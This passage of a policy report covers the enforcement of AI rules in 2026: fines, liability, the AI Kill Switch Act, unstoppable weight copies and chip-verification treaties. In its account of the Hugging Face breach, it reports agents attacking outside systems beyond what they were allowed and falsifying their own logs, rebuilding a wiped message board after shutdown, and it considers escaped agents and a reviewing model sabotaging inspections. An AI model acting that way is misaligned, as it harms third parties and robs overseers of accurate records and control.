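Very little has happened to developers so far. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a fine against a developer for losing control of an AI model, although California had sued OpenAI and the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic. The fines in American state laws are too small to influence a company with billions in revenue. European fines are much larger, but paying one can still cost less than delaying a product.

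| Sanction | Effect on the developer | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction order | It must repair a fault, such as a network block that agents can get past. | The European Commission can order repairs. |
| Fine | It pays, and usually carries on working. | The EU and California have fines. New York's start in January 2027. |
| Suspension | It must stop selling, using or training a model for a time. | The Commission can restrict sales. Bills in Congress would add American powers. |
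| Loss of permission | It must withdraw a model or give up a licence. | The Commission can order a withdrawal. Neither the EU nor the United States licenses frontier training. |
| Criminal liability | The company or its executives face prosecution. | General crimes such as fraud already apply. Bills in Congress would add penalties specific to AI. |

A correction order is the mildest of these measures and often the most useful, because repairing a network block protects people sooner than a fine does. But a developer will obey the order only if refusing costs more than complying, so the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a company that ignores one.

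### Fines in Europe, California and New York

The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum at the higher of the two and allows a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information the Commission has requested or gives misleading answers.

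| Law | Maximum fine | Who decides | Maximum for a firm with $20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission | $600 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | A court, if the attorney general sues | $1 million, then $3 million |

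New York's legislature had originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The final deal with the governor cut both by 90%.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking their own safety framework. They can't be fined for the incident itself, so a developer that followed its framework and reported on time would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its agents had broken into a hospital's computers.

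The EU has a higher maximum fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million, for practices the AI Act bans outright. Since 2 December these have included AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Losing control of an agent is not a banned practice, so the 3% maximum applies. It is defensible to punish an accident less than a deliberate sale, but losing control of an agent could do far more damage than selling an image generator.

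### Whether a fine deters

A simple way to estimate how strongly a fine deters is

expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more from doing so than the expected penalty. Suppose a firm has a turnover of $20 billion a year and a 10% chance of getting caught.

| Fine | Expected penalty | Time the firm takes to earn that much |
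|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover ($600 million) | $60 million | About 26 hours |
| Fixed $1 million | $100,000 | Less than 3 minutes |

If obeying the rule would delay a product by a month and cost the firm a month's revenue, about $1.7 billion, neither fine would come close to offsetting the gain from breaking it. The European fine would be too small even if the firm were certain to be caught. If the chance of detection were 10%, a fine would have to be about $16.7 billion, or 83% of annual turnover, to match the gain, and no legislature is likely to approve that.

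However, the gain is less than a month's revenue, because a delay mostly postpones sales and the firm also saves the cost of running the product. If rivals permanently captured 5% of the month's revenue, the delay would cost the firm about $83 million. A $600 million fine would then deter it once the chance of detection passed 14%, which auditors and inspectors could plausibly achieve. The $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

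The formula also omits much of what worries companies. A hospital or bank may drop a supplier whose agents attack strangers. A firm that broke the rule every month, with a 10% chance of detection each time, would have a 72% chance of being caught within a year. The Commission can also restrict sales. If Europe provided a quarter of the firm's revenue, a six-week ban there would cost it about $577 million in sales, nearly as much as the maximum fine.

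Fines can also encourage secrecy. If a company owed $600 million for an incident whether or not it reported it, and a concealed incident had a 10% chance of being detected, reporting would raise its expected fine from $60 million to $600 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine after a voluntary report were less than a tenth of the fine for concealment. SB 53 rightly penalises the failure to report and not the incident, but its maximum fine is too low for the difference to matter.

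### Prison and personal liability

When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, even though its executives decide what risks it takes. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the South African research firm World Wide Worx, told ITWeb that the only workable guardrails come with "serious consequences, like jail time". According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act would allow both civil and criminal penalties against a company that did not comply. The Sanders–Casar bill would send individuals to prison for developing superintelligence.

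Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and most serious crimes require intent. American law has a few exceptions. In 1975, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, because rats had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Park had not deliberately put the food at risk, but he had the authority to prevent the contamination and failed to, and he was fined $250. Congress could create a similar offence for an executive who had the power to seal a test network and left it open.

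A small fine would be fair for an honest mistake, but prison would be harsh and might discourage capable people from taking responsibility for safety. Prison is more suitable for lying to a regulator, destroying records or defying an order to stop. Volkswagen programmed its cars to cheat emissions tests, and in 2017 an American court sentenced one of its managers, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years in prison for his part in the deception.

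Prosecutors would also have to identify who made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record a named person for every consequential decision, along with the evidence, any objections and the answers to them. A reasonable choice that turned out badly would not count against the person who made it. They compare judging people by outcomes to judging surgeons by their death rates, which surgeons can keep low by refusing the sickest patients. The record would have to cover earlier decisions too, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. Otherwise, the company could just name whoever approved the final release.

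### Negligence, strict liability and proof

Fines go to the state, so a victim who wants compensation usually has to sue. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If sealing a test network costs $2 million and removes a 5% chance of $100 million in damage, it prevents $5 million in expected harm, so leaving the network open is probably negligent.

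Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It gives a developer a reason to run fewer dangerous tests and to make the ones it runs safer. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing for accidents that happen despite its care, however many tests it runs. Strict liability also saves a court from deciding what reasonable care means in a field with few settled practices.

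Senators have discussed a federal duty of care similar to negligence but enforceable before anyone suffers harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

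Even under strict liability, victims have to prove what caused their loss. If an agent enters a supplier's server with a stolen password, the best evidence of whose agent it was may be in the developer's logs, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their logs. When a person commits the violence, as at Tumbler Ridge, a developer can argue that the attacker's decision caused the deaths. Florida's suit over ChatGPT claims both negligence and strict liability and names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida would still have to prove what harm the chatbot caused.

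A legislature can help victims by shifting some of the burden of proof to developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds relevant evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face would need another legal basis to sue. A similar presumption against any developer that failed to keep reliable logs of its agents would also help companies that were harmed, and would give developers a strong reason to protect those logs.

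### Harm larger than the company

Damages cannot deter a company from risking a harm it could never pay for. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It would rationally refuse to spend $100 million a year on a precaution that removed the whole risk, although the precaution would be worth 100 times that to everyone else.

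Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident shows that the developer was also risking an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had money.

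Suppose a careless way of running tests creates a 1% annual chance of a $10 million injury and a one-in-a-million annual chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds an expected $10 million of harm each year. The smaller injury happens once in 100 years on average, so a court would have to add 100 years of that expected harm, or $1 billion, to the victim's $10 million in compensation. The developer could pay this, and the prospect of paying it would give the developer a reason to change its tests now.

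The punitive award depends on an estimate of the catastrophe's probability, which nobody can check. If the catastrophe is ten times more likely, the punitive damages rise to $10 billion, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by a factor of ten. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Legislation could remove the need to prove malice but not the constitutional limit. The proposal also requires a smaller accident to come first, so it cannot deter a developer whose first serious failure would be the catastrophe.

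Compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, makes a company pay before any accident. It would influence small developers most. Suppose a start-up has $100 million in assets and its research carries a 1% annual chance of causing $5 billion in damage. Without insurance, it expects to lose at most $1 million a year. If the law required $5 billion of cover, a fair premium would be at least $50 million a year. The start-up could save $25 million a year by halving the risk, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect its work.

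Insurers have little experience to base such a premium on. They may charge too little, or refuse cover and so decide which companies can do AI research. They also cannot cover the largest losses. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, hold roughly $700 billion in capital worldwide, far less than $10 trillion. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957, and together they now provide about $16 billion for an accident, but in return the law caps their liability. If AI companies obtained a similar cap, they would again have little financial reason to prevent losses above it.

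### Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act relies on stopping a dangerous system rather than putting a price on the harm. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted the bill passed before the session ended.

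The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. If an H100 chip rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the European and Californian compute thresholds. As computing gets cheaper, a model of the same size could fall below the limit. The bill applies only if the company also operates the system, offers it to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

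These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the whole system down. The text from the US House of Representatives sets out how the government could order them to do so:

1. The secretary of homeland security consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then decides, acting through CISA, that a covered incident has occurred.
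2. The secretary orders a response proportionate to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, notifies affected users where it can, and confirms that it has complied.
4. The department verifies this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review, and sends Congress a report on the incident.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

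An order could start with a measure milder than a shutdown. The bill mentions slowing the model's responses, limiting its users or computing power, disabling one capability, and moving services to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital using the model could then keep working while engineers investigated. But these are options for the department to consider when it writes its rules, and the bill does not require every order to try them in turn.

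Anadolu Agency points out that officials could not shut down a model themselves, because the company would carry out the order. This avoids giving the government direct access to every developer's servers, but it makes the order depend on the company's cooperation. A company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $20 billion a year, all from that model, it would take in about $55 million a day by leaving the model on, so it might find the fine affordable. The bill also lets the attorney general sue, and a court order would be much harder to ignore.

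The secretary could act only after an incident, however clear the warning signs. An order would also have no expiry date, unlike a suspension under the FRONTIER Act, so a company might have to go to court to end one that was no longer necessary. A time limit would reduce that risk without weakening the response to an emergency.

The bill requires companies to maintain a switch but does not expressly require them to practise using it. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it under independent observation. They also report that OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another one within days of the evaluations restarting. A shutdown is therefore useful only if the developer fixes the cause before turning the system back on.

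John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a weaker version, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a switch but let the company decide when to use it. He asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September 2026, but Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Lieu's thresholds would exempt most such software. Under Kennedy's bill, however, companies would face commercial pressure to delay using their switches.

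### Copies beyond the developer's reach

A developer can switch off only the computers it controls. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and someone with a one-gigabit connection could copy it in less than half an hour. If a thief or an escaped agent had already made a copy, shutting down the original would not stop the copy from running. Nor would a shutdown remove any malicious code that agents had planted on other people's servers.

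Licensed copies are easier to shut down, because a developer's contract with a cloud company can require the company to stop running the model on request. Developers have no such contract with everyone who downloads the parameters of an open-weight model, and removing the official download would leave every existing copy working.

The Kill Switch Act may not cover a developer that only publishes weights, because a covered company has to operate the system and offer it through an online service. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting the same model would qualify, but it could switch off only its own copies. The department would have to consider how developers distribute weights when it updates the bill's definitions, so it might extend the duties to open-weight developers. Those developers would still be unable to switch off copies running on other people's computers.

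Orders to large cloud providers would still help, since most people do not own the chips needed to run many copies of a large model. But these orders would not stop a determined group with its own hardware, because three or four data-centre chips can hold a 200-gigabyte model. A regulator therefore has to intervene before an open-weight model is published.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The quickest official action against a frontier model was a set of export controls, not a penalty for breaking an AI safety rule. The controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June. The Commerce Department imposed them after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The episode shows how fast a government can act if it uses an existing power.

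The attack on Hugging Face led to slower proceedings. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general joined the coalition (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and other developers, and press reports suggested that it would probably escalate its probe (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident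 notices*). No charges or settlement from the federal probe had become public by early December.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind by an American state. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, but those suits concern a finished product.

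California's two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, a traditional claim against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it surrender any profits from the practices he challenges, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than fines under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The suit mentions 80 or more incidents. It is unlikely that all of them broke SB 53, but even 80 violations would bring at most $80 million in fines.

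The nuisance claim is uncertain. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint, which was in a great many homes. The attack in this case hit one company, so California will probably have to persuade the court that the risk to everyone else was serious enough. Its unfair competition claim may be easier to prove if, as Bonta alleges, OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it supervised its tests.

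OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. This defence has some force, since suing the company that disclosed the most could lead others to disclose less. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested this allegation, but if it is true, OpenAI deserves little credit for openness.

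In Europe, enforcement has so far consisted of questions to developers. The AI Office first asked the largest developers about their security, their use of outside testers and how they monitor released models. On 6 November it also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible later step, although some headlines said one was already under way.

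In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, market withdrawals and fines (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself. That would strengthen any later case, since the Commission would otherwise rely largely on evidence from the companies it wanted to fine.

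The Commission has to show that the AI Act applied before it can fine anyone for the attack itself. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies this as the open question, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market. That is a sensible line, but the exemption is not clearly worded that way. If the Commission imposed a fine on this reading, OpenAI could challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

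## Could the rules be enforced across borders?

A government can inspect and fine only the developers in its jurisdiction, but an AI agent can break into a computer in any country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Australian officials have no right to inspect a laboratory in California, so they have to rely on American rules to prevent another breach.

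A strict American rule might only move the dangerous work abroad. A developer could rent a data centre in a country without the rule, and its researchers could follow. Even if nobody moved, foreign competitors would catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, guessed that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Companies would have a strong reason to leave if a rule banned training, but less reason if it only required them to seal a test network, which costs much less than relocating.

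Governments that want strict limits therefore want their rivals to accept the same limits, and want proof that they are keeping them. Let q be the chance that a rival secretly carries on, b the benefit to a country if both stop, and l its loss if it stops alone, with b and l measured against a race in which neither stops. Stopping is worthwhile only if

(1 − q)b > ql, or q < b / (b + l)

If a government would lose nine times as much by stopping alone as it would gain by stopping together with its rival, it should stop only if it thinks the rival is less than 10% likely to cheat. Two governments that would both prefer to stop together could keep racing because each thinks the other is 20% likely to cheat. Verification, the methods one party uses to confirm that another is keeping an agreement, can lower that estimate.

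Honest governments need verification too. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a country without a secret AI programme must still convince its rivals that it has none.

### Why chips can be counted

Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a large training run for a frontier model needs thousands of physical chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Very few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

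Enforcement through chips starts with a register, for which inspectors record each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging, sale and installation. Chips already in use are harder to register. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but linked only 15% to specific buildings. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably do better.

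The owners then move their chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. This also makes a forbidden training run easier to stop, because the operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from one place.

Inspectors next check what the chips are running, mainly to tell the training of a new model from the ordinary use of an existing one. Power consumption and network traffic can help them distinguish the two, and cameras show whether anyone has tampered with the hardware. Inspectors can also test a developer's description of a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. The inspectors pick an interval at random, retrain from the earlier copy and check whether the result matches the later one. This can expose a false description of that run, but not a separate run on undeclared chips.

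If doubts remain, the owner can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Governments may need this fallback for some time. Barnett says monitoring methods have to advance beyond prototypes before they could withstand a state's attempt to defeat them.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty, based on these steps, to halt work on superintelligence. The United States and China would lead it and form its first Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and the two countries could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

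The treaty divides training runs into three bands. The last column below gives the calculated training time on 16 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Under 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years |

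Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The limit is this low so that a group with 16 unmonitored H100s would have to run them for about five years to break the ban (last column).

The ban would also stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and developers of specialised systems such as self-driving cars would get exemptions. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after researchers have solved problems of AI control reliably for years, among other conditions.

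The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Today, a 10²⁴-FLOP training run would take about five years on 16 chips. If training became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could match that run in about 67 days three years from now. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Members would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join. Barnett writes that in extreme cases states might have to disrupt AI development by military force. That threat could work against a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily use it against the other. If either cheated, the other would probably abandon the treaty and resume the race.

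Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement. They propose reaching it in stages, beginning with openness and measures to build trust.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared this treaty with seven other proposals in July 2026. They divide enforcement into three tasks:

- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: every new chip has to reach a monitored facility.
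- Detecting hidden capacity: inspectors have to find existing chips that nobody has declared.
- Preventing escape from control: monitored chips must not do forbidden work.

They found that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape. Their tables list 15 kinds of measure against escape, 11 against acquisition and 8 for detection. Two of the eight proposals include no way of finding hidden chips. These counts don't reflect quality, since one good measure can be worth more than five weak ones, but a plan with no means of detection is clearly incomplete.

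Detection is also likely to fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which the policy stops working. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to find smaller sites. As the threshold falls, monitoring known chips becomes more expensive but remains possible, while inspectors eventually cannot tell a site with hidden chips from an ordinary building. The table adds a calculation of how quickly each site could reach the treaty's limit, again at 40% of top speed.

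| Size of site | Power needed | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or hospital | 29 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 289 days |

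Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection starts to fail below about 10,000 H100s, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors to find far smaller sites. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a training run forbidden by the treaty in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. The same site would need almost eight years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it also permits more capable models.

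The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on one study of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But a government that disguised a site might hide 10,000 chips or more. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips worldwide are unaccounted for.

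Controlling production would make detection easier. If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn against putting all the research effort into detection, because progress on it may be harder than on the other two tasks.

### Why research is harder to verify than training

Developing new training methods often takes little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every group of chips that small. However, some ideas work only at large scale, so a secret team would eventually need a bigger, more visible site to test them.

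Inspectors can also watch researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them matter to frontier AI. He guesses that a legal ban would cut total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a ban on research. Eight are aimed at secret projects, 12 at organisations that have declared themselves, five at known chips, and three at stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Within each group, he ranks the mechanisms by an informal judgement of their drawbacks, such as loss of privacy, and their likely benefits, but he did not test or score them. He says that five of the 28, including a proposal that leaders publicly condemn cheating, are not verification in the usual sense.

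#### Whistleblowers

Scher ranks whistleblowing first among mechanisms against secret projects. If a government secretly hired 40 researchers to develop a banned training method, one of them could contact an international body through an anonymous channel and name the site. Scher suggests asylum for the whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might have no fines to share, in which case its members would have to fund the rewards.

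The mechanism depends on people being involved. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a secret project will need fewer employees, so fewer people will be able to report it.

#### Automated code review

A known AI company would let an AI model read its code, experiment logs and research documents. The model would report only possible violations, such as a file that contains a new training algorithm, so the company's other secrets would stay private. A human inspector would then examine the reported file.

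Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code, that nobody could trick the reviewing model, and that the model was not sabotaging the review. They would also want records that a developer's models cannot alter, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs during the Hugging Face breach.

#### Inspections

If a whistleblower's report seemed credible, inspectors could ask an international judge for a warrant to search the site. Scher suggests appointing the judge with the host country's consent. The inspectors would arrive at short notice, copy files and interview staff. Researchers usually keep notes on their experiments, so a real project would probably leave evidence.

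The treaty banning chemical weapons already lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. No country has ever used this right. It is unclear whether this is because the right deters cheating or because governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

Scher also recommends reviewing training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a method on eight chips and then want thousands to exploit it. If all large clusters were monitored, inspectors could notice the method when the team tried to use it.

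### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, a colleague of Scher's, asked in August 2026 what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. He described 15 developments and classified five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The reversible ones include states' refusal to allow inspections, since leaders can change their minds. He classified more efficient training methods as almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot forget them.

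His most important point is that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Because models are easy to copy, no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If states waited until a catastrophically dangerous model existed, they would therefore have to monitor every small group of chips that could run it, whereas if they acted earlier they could concentrate on the large sites where developers train such models.

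Gains in training efficiency are hard to plan for because the estimates Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty means nobody can say how much time governments have left.

Barnett wants governments to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated, require new chips to confirm their location in order to work, and make developers report capabilities and incidents. He does not ask governments to halt AI now, and many of these steps would be useful even if no halt ever came.

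Barnett calls the costs relatively small, which is doubtful for his proposal to limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large cloud companies. A foreign customer who rents can lose access overnight, as some of Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026, and many governments would rather own their chips.

### Nuclear and biological arms control

Nuclear and biological arms control show what inspections can add. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every country without nuclear weapons accepts visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors measure the nuclear material a country has declared, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the official records.

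The system failed in Iraq, which tried to build a nuclear bomb in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Governments discovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. They then agreed on stronger rules. In countries that accept these rules, inspectors can visit undeclared sites and test dust and soil for traces of nuclear material.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would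 miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

Large-scale AI training is more like the nuclear case, because it needs scarce equipment and a lot of electricity. AI research resembles biology, where a small laboratory can do forbidden work that looks much like permitted work. Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on very large training runs, at least at known sites, but would struggle to enforce a ban on researching particular ideas.

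Neither comparison is exact. Nuclear material leaves physical traces, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip. A country that stole a model could also duplicate it by copying a file, which is impossible with a stolen bomb.

### Objections to a chip treaty

Military secrecy may be the hardest obstacle. The United States and China may both keep AI chips in military data centres where they would not want foreign inspectors. Exempting those sites would ruin a strict treaty, since 10,000 exempt chips could complete a banned run in three days. Barnett counters that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. He also suggests using satellite images, power data and supply records to monitor sites that inspectors cannot enter.

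The START treaties show that rivals can agree to inspections, but those inspectors mainly had to count missiles and warheads. Counting chips does not reveal what they are running, and neither do satellites or power data. A military site with many chips would therefore still need inspectors, or would have to keep the chips switched off. Such arrangements can also break down. Inspections under New START, the last of those treaties, stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

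Commercial secrecy is easier to deal with. An inspector with access to a data centre could learn how a company builds its models, and Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan. Automated checks could reduce that risk by reporting only whether a rule has been broken. But inspectors will need physical access until both sides trust the equipment.

Smuggling makes chips harder to count because it leaves no proper sales records. It would help if future chips stopped working unless they confirmed their location, but the millions already in use lack this feature, so someone still has to find them.

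A ban on research could also become an excuse for surveillance. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. He warns that governments could misuse such methods for political repression, and recommends automated checks that alert a human only when they find something suspicious. These checks protect the privacy of ordinary work, but they would not stop a government from calling a critic's research forbidden. The case for lie detectors is especially weak. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability, but thinks even a poor signal could prompt further investigation. Such a signal could just as easily direct suspicion at innocent people.

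The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China, which already lead in AI. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and governments would otherwise do nothing. It is less persuasive to a country such as India or France, which might want limits on AI but not ones that the United States and China could change without its agreement. A larger council would be fairer, but Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change quickly.

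### US–China talks in December 2026

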